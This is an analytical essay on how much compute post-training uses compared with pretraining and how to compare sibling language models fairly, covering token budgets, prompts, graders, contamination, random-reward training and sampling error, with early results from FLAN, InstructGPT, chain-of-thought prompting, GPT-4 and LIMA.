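Xiaomi provides one of the clearest figures: $2.6 million for MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. During this training, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. To get a share, one also needs the cost of pretraining, which can be roughly estimated. Pro has 42 billion active parameters and Xiaomi pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, so

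C ≈ 6 × (42 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

At DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP, that would be about $12 million, so reinforcement learning would equal roughly a fifth of pretraining. The same method gives about 13% for Flash. If Xiaomi paid more per FLOP than DeepSeek-AI did, both shares would be smaller. These estimates also leave out mid-training, the short fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, and a later stage in which Xiaomi distilled several specialised teachers into the final model. Even so, Pro's ratio is about four times R1's 5%, though pretraining is still much larger than reinforcement learning.

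Microsoft AI used 4,864 chips for its largest training job after pretraining, which is a large number given that it pretrained the base on about 8,000 chips of a slightly older type. But comparing the compute used in the two jobs also requires knowing how long each ran. The largest job is also only part of the compute added after pretraining, because Microsoft AI trained three specialists separately and then combined them.

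Its mid-training compute is easier to count. After pretraining on 30 trillion tokens, the model was trained on another 3.55 trillion. With about 35 billion active parameters, that comes to 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than a fifth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. If two models built on the same base differed by a stage of this size, mid-training could be the largest part of the compute added after pretraining, and counting only reinforcement learning would miss it.

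The larger version of DeepSeek-V4, Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times V3's figure. Judging by the number of teacher models, post-training had become much more elaborate since V3. But we can't work out post-training's share of the total compute from that number, because reinforcement learning for one teacher could use many times as much compute as for another.

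Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is similar. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Moonshot AI trained nine specialist models, divided by subject and by how long they reason, and distilled them into one model. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that the reinforcement learning used 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines in which the model could carry out tasks. This count can't be converted into GPU-hours, because a sandbox might run for seconds or hours.

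K3 also shows that post-training's share of compute doesn't have to keep rising. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports the developers' argument that open models had stayed at around a trillion parameters and improved mainly through better reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI also increased the size, to 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active per token. A larger base needs more pretraining compute per token, so post-training can grow a lot without taking a larger share.

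No comparable breakdown appears to be public for the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or SpaceXAI. Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute. They could study MiniMax and Z.ai only because both had to publish their spending after listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They hope for similar documents when OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public. Such filings would help with company totals, but those from MiniMax and Z.ai did not break spending down by model, so Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each final run.

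## Testing the models on equal terms

Two models built on the same base can score differently because of the test rather than their training. One model may write far more before it answers, the prompt may suit it better, it may have seen the questions before, or its higher score may be due to chance. Each of these effects can be as large as the gains that developers report from post-training.

### Inference compute

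Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, distinguish two ways to use more compute on a question. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or it can make several separate attempts, from which a vote or a checker picks the answer. Their theory reproduces a pattern that others had observed, in which accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

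accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens).

This can only hold over part of the range, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. If b is 15 points, a model that writes ten times as many tokens as its sibling scores 15 points higher, even if the two would do equally well at the same length.

Compute budgets are easier to match for siblings than for unrelated models. Siblings usually have the same number of active parameters, so each token takes about the same compute in either one, and matching token counts nearly matches the budgets. But because of attention, one chain of 32,000 tokens takes somewhat more compute than 32 answers of 1,000 tokens.

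To match token budgets, it is usually better to give the reasoning model's sibling more attempts than to cap the reasoning model at the sibling's usual length. If the reasoning model writes 8,000 tokens per question and its sibling writes 800, the sibling can make ten attempts and submit its most common answer. A cap is unfair to the reasoning model because it cuts the model off before it reaches an answer, and the grader marks the question wrong.

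Majority voting can raise a model's score a lot. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems from AIME 2024, a 30-question American mathematics competition, with single attempts and 86.7% with a majority vote. Voting requires short answers that software can compare, so it works for competition mathematics but not for software repairs. Pass@k is not a substitute for voting, because it counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, and a user often can't tell which attempt is right.

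The most informative report plots each model's score at several token limits. A model whose curve is higher everywhere is better at any length, but if the curves cross, the better model depends on how many tokens the user will allow. The report should also include how many tokens each model actually used, because models with the same cap can use different amounts. DeepSeek-AI capped R1 at 32,768 tokens on every benchmark, for example, but R1 writes less on easy problems and more on hard ones.

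A change in the length limit can also distort a comparison of two versions from the same training run. At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek-AI raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. Anyone comparing versions from before and after that step would be measuring the effect of the higher limit as well as the extra training.

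Scores at each model's normal settings are the right comparison for choosing which model to use. Reasoning training teaches a model to use a long answer well, and matching budgets removes that real advantage. Matched budgets show whether the training improved the model's reasoning for a given amount of compute. If a gap disappears at matched budgets, a developer could have had most of the gain by running the other model for longer.

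### Prompts and graders

Base models need solved examples or a text to continue, while chat models need the markers of their own template, so giving both the same prompt can handicap one of them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models on MATH-500 with and without the official chat template, and the template lowered their scores substantially. Reinforcement learning measured from the lower score will look more effective than it is. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-specialised base, they found that much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to its score without the template before reinforcement learning.

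Even an irrelevant prompt can change a model's score. The blog post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes one that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for this problem in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model that was well below the one in Qwen's own releases or in standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the starting model, when tested properly, did better than the trained model. The low scores probably came from the wrong answer format, poor extraction of answers, an unsuitable sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness), or too low a limit on output. Some of the better baselines used solved examples where the trained models had none, so the comparison isn't perfectly equal. But adding examples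 takes almost no effort, so training that is claimed to improve reasoning should at least do better than that.

Few-shot examples can also hurt performance. DeepSeek-AI reports that they consistently lowered R1's scores, and advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. It removed the examples from several benchmarks but kept three for DROP, a reading test.

This warning doesn't hold for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment with 76.77% accuracy without examples and 91.29% with thirty. The examples probably helped because they showed the boundaries between levels, which a model can't work out by reasoning. A tester should therefore try each model with and without examples. The tester should also choose the prompts on a separate set of questions, because the best of many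 prompts will seem better than it is when judged on the questions used to pick it.

The software that marks the answers is another source of error. It can reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such automatic checkers. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the right one. In another study, the method of extracting the final answer shifted MATH scores by up to 10 points. These errors affect sibling models unequally, because post-training often teaches a model to write its answer in the form the checker expects. Reading a sample of each model's rejected answers is an easy way to see whether the checker is rejecting correct ones.

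### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any problems from a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was too recent to be in either model's training data. These results are hard to explain without memorisation.

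Contamination in a shared base may affect siblings' scores unequally, because post-training can make one model better at retrieving what it memorised. Post-training data can also contain test questions that only one sibling saw. And a model can benefit from practice without having seen any of the questions. If a developer trains it on thousands of competition problems with short numerical answers, it will be well prepared for AIME, but its score may overstate how well it does mathematics in other forms.

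DeepSeek-AI removed any training text that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. For R1's post-training, it took mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023. It acknowledges that filtering by matching sequences can't catch paraphrases, so benchmarks released before 2024 may still be contaminated. Questions written after both models were trained are the best protection against contamination. New problems generated by a program are also good, though they tend to be narrower.

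### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning but gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Even so, the model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and rewarding only a particular wrong answer to each question added 24.1. Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo 2 models. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

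Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to contamination. They generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and repeated the training. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues' results on newer questions also suggest contamination. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, written after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the rewards that didn't use the true answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

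Shao and colleagues suggest instead that training reinforced a useful habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It got 60.9% of MATH-500 questions right when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90%. But this can't be the whole explanation. At the original accuracies, a 90% share gives

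0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 ≈ 57.6%,

a gain of 8 points, not 21. Even if every answer had used code, the score would have been only 60.9%. The answers must also have improved in some other way.

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* proposes how random rewards could strengthen a habit. The training algorithm clips each update, so a token's probability can grow by at most a fixed fraction. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random updates might therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do.

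Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that clipping makes the model more confident but gives it no useful learning signal. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which is evidence that contamination in Qwen is not the only cause. In their account, random rewards do harm when they reward wrong answers, and a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers to reward. They cite work by Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent gain from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

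Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the account of Chen and colleagues directly. They took two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so both trained on the same number of wrongly rewarded answers. Over 16 runs, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points on newly generated arithmetic problems, and the later version gained 4.5. So something about the model itself must matter, besides the quality of the answers it trains on. Leaked answers can't explain the gain either, because the problems were synthetic.

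In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model had no mathematics to learn from in either case, so the improvement must have come from making better use of abilities it already had, perhaps just by following the format.

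Contamination probably explains a good part of the gain on MATH-500, because the gain shrinks so much on new questions, but it can't explain all of it. An irrelevant prompt also added 19.4 points to the same model's score on the same test, nearly as much as random rewards did. A rise in a sibling's score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from the rewards. The best control is to train a third sibling with random rewards and see how much of the gain remains.

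### Sampling error

If a model answers n independent questions once each and gets a fraction p right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 80% on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/30) ≈ 0.073, or about 7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 66% to 94%. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so a lead of 3 points on AIME is about one more correct answer.

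*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured the variation by testing nine models 20 times each with different random seeds. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1, with the largest on the 30-question AIME 2024 and the 40-question AMC 2023. The upper figures look too high to be standard deviations, since independent attempts at 30 questions can't produce one above about 9 points. They may describe the spread between runs instead. Either way, a single run on a test this small can't show which of two closely matched models is better.

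DeepSeek-AI averages scores over repeated attempts, with 64 for each AIME question. This reduces the random variation between attempts, but not the variation that comes from which questions are on the test. For example, two models might both average 80% on 30 questions. If one has an 80% chance on every question, averaging 64 attempts at each reduces its standard error from 7.3 points to 0.9. If the other always solves the same 24 questions and fails the same 6, repeating the test adds no information. Its score could be much higher or lower on a different 30 questions, and only a test with more questions can reduce that uncertainty.

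Giving both siblings the same questions helps, because what matters is then only the questions on which they differ. If model A alone solves x of the n questions and model B alone solves y, the standard error of the gap is

√(x + y − (x − y)²/n)/n.

Suppose model A solves 24 of 30 questions and model B solves 20, a gap of 13 percentage points. If A solves every question B does plus four more, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points. If A alone solves eight questions and B alone solves four, the standard error is about 11 points, and the gap could easily be chance.

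Training also involves luck. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues with stored answers, the later version of OLMo 2 started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run finished at 80%. Anyone who saw only that run would badly overestimate the method. Comparing two finished models can show which is better, but showing that one training recipe is better than another takes several training runs.

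### Whether to test the base model

These comparisons assume that a base model's score is meaningful. Chan and colleagues argue that the score doesn't measure reasoning at all, since a base model may not be attempting the task.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with 13 base models. One prompt is "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. Another swaps the second sentence for "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann. Over 7,600 prompts of each type, most of the models usually completed both with the half of the opening sentence that hadn't been repeated. They conclude that even the valid answers were by-products of a tendency to copy. The experiment is good evidence that a right answer can come from a shallow pattern, but weaker evidence that instruction tuning fixes this, because they tested no tuned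 models.

Chan and colleagues argue that solved examples may not make the task clear to a model, because it may only copy the examples' format or their mix of answers. They recommend that researchers who study reasoning should mainly test models that have had post-training.

This is reasonable advice for comparing two post-trained siblings, which doesn't require a score for the base. But measuring how much post-training added does require some measure of the base's ability. Chan and colleagues accept that base scores often correlate with scores after post-training and are useful for tracking development, but they object that the difference between the two scores mixes better reasoning with better instruction-following. So it seems best to treat the base's score as a lower bound on its ability, and the measured gain as an upper bound on what post-training added to that ability.

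A model's base score can also be a poor predictor of its score after further training. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo 2 that each solved 3.5% of the researchers' arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other.

### A comparison of base and instruction-tuned models

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, January 2026) shows how much the choice of test conditions matters. It compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions using pass@20, the share of questions on which at least one of 20 attempts was right. The tests included GSM8K and MedCalc, a set of over 1,000 clinical calculations. The table gives percentage scores for four of the larger models, with the base model's score first.

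| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | MedCalc, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 / 67.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 | 70.1 / 60.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 | 51.7 / 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 | 63.0 / 65.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 | 76.2 / 70.1 |

The base models were ahead by 27 to 33 points on GSM8K without examples, but the gap nearly disappeared with eight examples. Llama 3 70B can't have learned school arithmetic from eight examples, so its score of 58.2% without them must mostly reflect how the researchers ran the test.

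Two features of the test favoured the base models. First, Munjal and colleagues varied the base models' 20 attempts by starting each with a different likely first token, but they sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, at which a model gives almost the same answer every time. Varied attempts improve a model's pass@20 score, while 20 near-copies help little more than a single attempt. Second, the tuned models had to write their reasoning and answer in JSON, a strict data format, while a small helper model extracted the base models' answers from free text. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left identical sampling to future work.

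The MedCalc results have the same weakness. The base model scored higher in six of the eight pairs the researchers list, but two of those six look unreliable. The base scores for SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B are identical to two decimal places in six of seven categories, which is probably a copying error.

The researchers also used Math-Perturb Hard, which alters MATH-500 problems so that the usual solution no longer works. The tuned Kimi K2's score fell from 94.2% on the originals to 76.3%, and the tuned Llama 3 70B's fell from 59.8% to 22.2%. These drops suggest that the tuned models rely partly on familiar solutions, but some of the altered problems may simply be harder. Munjal and colleagues give no scores for the base models on this test, so the results can't show that instruction tuning caused the drops.

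The results also depended on the grader. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen3 14B beat the tuned version by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another. For Kimi K2, changing the grader reversed which version was ahead. The study is therefore strong evidence that test conditions can create a 30-point gap between models built on the same base, but it does little to show that base models reason better than tuned ones.

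### Checklist

- Record the tokens each model used, and compare scores at several matched budgets as well as at normal settings.
- Give each model the prompt format that suits it, with and without examples, and choose prompts on separate questions.
- Use the same grader for both, and read a sample of the answers it rejected.
- Include questions written after both models were trained.
- When crediting a gain to reinforcement learning, test the starting model at its best and train a control with random rewards.
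- Run small tests many times, compare the models question by question, and give the standard error of the gap.
- State the sampling method, temperature, output limit and number of attempts for each model.

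## Early evidence: instruction tuning and prompting against scale, 2021 to 2023

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers found several ways to greatly improve a pretrained model's performance with a little extra training or only a change to the prompt. The results made size look less important than people had thought, especially when raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to one with 175 billion. But the studies measured different things, with some counting problems solved and others asking people which of two answers they preferred. In many of them, part of the gain came from getting the model to answer in the form the test required.

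### FLAN and Flan-PaLM

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested whether training a model to follow instructions on some tasks helps it with others. They started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, and rewrote 62 existing datasets as requests, using ten templates for each. A translation example might begin "Please translate this sentence to French". They called the tuned model FLAN.

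"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" grouped its datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and tested each model only on clusters left out of its tuning. For example, the model tested on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) was a copy of the base tuned on other kinds of task, so the gains can't come from practice at the task being tested.

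The tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is

6 × (137 × 10^9) × (2.46 × 10^8) ≈ 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP.

The collection of text used for pretraining held 2.49 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times as many.

FLAN's best-known result is that it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had solved examples in its prompt. The two models have different bases, so comparing FLAN with its own base, LaMDA-PT, is more useful here. FLAN generally did better than LaMDA-PT when neither had examples, and FLAN without examples was still comparable or better when LaMDA-PT had a few. Much of what tuning added was therefore the ability to do the tasks without examples.

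FLAN beat its base model, LaMDA-PT, on only three of seven tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to. In these tests, the model finishes a sentence, which a base model does anyway, so instructions add little. FLAN's multiple-choice prompts also listed the permitted answers, while LaMDA-PT got the prompts written for GPT-3. But extra practice and a familiar layout can't explain all of FLAN's gains, because the model did much worse on new tasks when it was tuned on the same tasks without written instructions.

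In 2022 Google applied the method to PaLM, a base with 540 billion parameters, again using a tiny fraction of the pretraining compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the tuned model, Flan-PaLM, at 75.2% on MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt, and U-PaLM, a version of PaLM that had a little more pretraining instead, at 70.7%. The comparison is rough because the scores come from separate papers that may have prompted the models differently. But both models had examples in the prompt, so the 4.5-point gap is probably not just due to Flan-PaLM following the format better.

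### InstructGPT and the preferences of raters

OpenAI built its InstructGPT models from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and to rank four to nine model outputs per prompt. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for supervised tuning, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

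Supervised tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). The version with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples to get it to follow instructions. Raters also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, with or without that prompt, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. This result became the most quoted evidence that tuning could make up for scale.

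The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. Many of the differences raters saw were in whether the model attempted the request. Ouyang and colleagues asked both large models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, while InstructGPT began writing the story. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that wasn't quite correct. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the difference, and GPT-3 did answer the programming question about half the time.

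A model that attempts the task is more useful than one that doesn't, so the preference is evidence of usefulness, but it is poor evidence that the small model could solve harder problems. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested models on removing offensive words from a sentence, a task with a checkable result. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, and an InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time. The large InstructGPT model scored 35.6%, far above the small one but not clearly different from GPT-3, which had not been instruction-tuned.

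Ouyang and colleagues also found that the models people preferred were not always more accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3, but the smallest did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pretraining text into the training reduced these declines, but InstructGPT remained behind GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD.

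Another experiment compared models that all started from the largest GPT-3. The researchers tuned one copy on FLAN's datasets and another on a similar collection called T0, using about a million examples for each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN copy 78% of the time and to the T0 copy 79% of the time. They also liked both copies slightly less than one tuned only on the contractors' written answers, a far smaller set. So the same base, tuned on different data, can give models that users value very differently. The test used the kind of prompt that InstructGPT's data came from, so the result doesn't mean FLAN's data was worse in general.

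### Chain-of-thought prompting

Prompting could also produce large gains without further training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight solved arithmetic problems, as in ordinary few-shot prompting, but wrote out the working in each solution. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

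The table gives their percentage scores on GSM8K for several sizes of two Google models.

| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with working | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

PaLM 540B, the largest PaLM model, narrowly beat the previous best result of 55%, which came from a GPT-3 model tuned for the task and paired with a second model that checked its answers. The gain from prompting is measured in problems solved, so it is better evidence of capability than raters' preferences. It also depended on the difficulty of the problems. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on one-step problems with either kind of prompt, but its score on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, rose from 42.2% to 94.7%.

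Writing out the working also uses more inference compute, so Wei and colleagues tested whether extra tokens were enough. They had LaMDA 137B write a row of dots before its answer, and it scored 6.4%, about the same as when it answered directly. It scored 6.1% when it wrote the working after the answer. The content of the steps therefore seems to matter, and the steps have to come before the answer. The dots are an imperfect control, though, because the researchers matched their number to the length of the equation, which is much shorter than a full written solution.

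In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues then showed that the examples weren't necessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer. With this prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model, solved 78.7% of the MultiArith problems instead of 17.7%, and its score on GSM8K roughly quadrupled, from 10.4% to 40.7%.

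The prompt's wording mattered mainly in whether it encouraged reasoning. On MultiArith, starting the answer with "First," gave 77.3%. "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5% and a remark about a good restaurant gave 17.5%, no better than the unmodified prompt. The step-by-step prompt did not help on every task. It lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%.

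Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3, so the effects of prompting and tuning can be compared. These are the largest models' percentage scores on MultiArith.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
| Eight examples with working | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

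The single-sentence prompt helped the instruction-tuned text-davinci-001 far more than it helped GPT-3, and a tester who used only that prompt would have concluded that tuning improved reasoning by 29 points. But with eight worked examples, GPT-3 scored 7.5 points higher than text-davinci-001. Tuning seems to have made the model's arithmetic ability easier to elicit without improving it.

The last column may not show a further gain from better tuning, because OpenAI's public index of its models later listed text-davinci-002 as built on code-davinci-002, a base trained on program code. If that listing is right, text-davinci-002 doesn't share a base with GPT-3 and should be compared with code-davinci-002 instead. In the chain-of-thought study, Wei and colleagues measured 63.1% for code-davinci-002 and 46.9% for text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, so here, too, the base did better than the tuned model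 when the prompt included worked examples.

### Why the gains depended on scale

PaLM 62B with worked examples scored 29.9% on GSM8K, while PaLM 540B without them scored 17.9%. A better prompt therefore outweighed a nearly ninefold difference in size. Later work on compute-equivalent gain converts comparisons like this into amounts of training compute. But when both models were given worked examples, the larger one scored nearly twice as high as the smaller one, so prompting widened the gap between them from 8 points to 27.

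One reason is that errors compound across steps. Suppose a problem takes four steps and a model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others. It then solves the problem with probability q⁴, which is 81% for q = 0.95 but only 6% for q = 0.5. Writing out the steps lets a model work on them one at a time, but this helps little if it gets half of them wrong.

This fits what Wei and colleagues saw in the models' answers. The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, made simple arithmetic mistakes, and often failed to reach a final answer. The researchers also read 45 of PaLM 62B's wrong solutions and found that the model had misunderstood the problem in 20 and left out a step in 18. PaLM 540B corrected a large share of both kinds of error. In a problem about cutting 4 feet of wire into 6-inch pieces, for example, PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6, while PaLM 540B first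 converted the feet to inches.

Instruction tuning showed a similar pattern in the FLAN paper, which tested five model sizes. Tuning improved performance on new tasks for models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but worsened it for those with 8 billion or fewer. The paper suggests that learning roughly 40 tasks may have used up the small models' capacity. However, the later success of small instruction-tuned models suggests that 8 billion parameters is not too few in general.

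Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting starts to help at around 100 billion parameters. This was not a sharp limit, since worked examples with reasoning steps raised PaLM 62B's score on GSM8K by 20 points. The model size needed also depended on how much help the prompt gave. Kojima and colleagues used no worked examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step", which raised PaLM 62B's GSM8K score by just 3.5 points, from 7.0% to 10.5%, but PaLM 540B's by 30.5, from 12.5% to 43.0%.

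These comparisons across sizes involve different bases, but they show that the same prompt or tuning method can add almost nothing on one base and 39 points on another. A smaller model therefore may not gain as much from a method as a large one does.

### The GPT-4 exam comparison

In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI compared a large base model with a version of it tuned on human feedback, giving both multiple-choice questions from exams designed for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's performance on exams came mainly from pretraining.

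The prompts help explain why the gap was so small. They contained solved questions from a similar exam, with explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing an answer. The prompts therefore gave the base model much of what instruction tuning would otherwise have supplied: the task, the answer format, and the habit of reasoning first. If OpenAI had given the base model only the questions, the tuned model would probably have scored much higher.

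The result is still a good reason not to treat rater preference as a measure of problem-solving. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the base model's 85% of the time, while the same general method changed GPT-4's average exam score by 0.3 points. The two figures come from different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison. By comparison with that 0.3-point change, the gap between model generations was large. GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored at about the 10th. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of that gain came from scale.

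Gains and losses can also cancel out in an average, and exams cover only part of what tuning changes. On TruthfulQA, the GPT-4 base model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5, but it improved a lot after tuning. OpenAI hadn't checked whether the tuning data contained questions from that test, so some of the improvement may come from contamination. The probabilities that the base model assigned to its answers on MMLU matched how often those answers were right, but tuning made the match much poorer.

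### LIMA

If tuning mostly teaches a model how to present what it already knows, a small amount should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* by tuning Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing set.

The examples contained about 750,000 tokens, and training made 15 passes over them. By the 6ND rule, this took at most about 4.4 × 10^18 FLOP, one forty-fifth of FLAN's tuning compute. The base model was about half the size of FLAN's. The researchers tested a version chosen from between the fifth and tenth passes, so its tuning took even less compute.

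Zhou and colleagues collected one answer from each model to each of 300 prompts and had crowd workers compare the answers in pairs. The workers judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than that of Google's chatbot Bard in 58% of cases. The only other model in the comparison known to share LIMA's base was a version of LLaMA 65B tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. The workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers to this model's, although LIMA was tuned on only 1,000 examples.

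The LIMA paper proposes the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. An experiment with conversations supports the part about format. LIMA's tuning examples contained no conversations, and 45.2% of its replies in live dialogues were excellent. When the researchers added 30 sample conversations and tuned the base again, the share rose to 76.1%. Thirty examples probably didn't teach the model much about the subjects it discussed, but they could easily have taught it to keep track of earlier turns.

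The claim about capabilities needs evidence from problems with known answers, because the raters judged advice, recipes and stories instead. The experiments on the amount of data have the same limit. Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on sixteen times as many examples did not improve its helpfulness as graded by ChatGPT, but mathematical ability can keep improving after helpfulness levels off.

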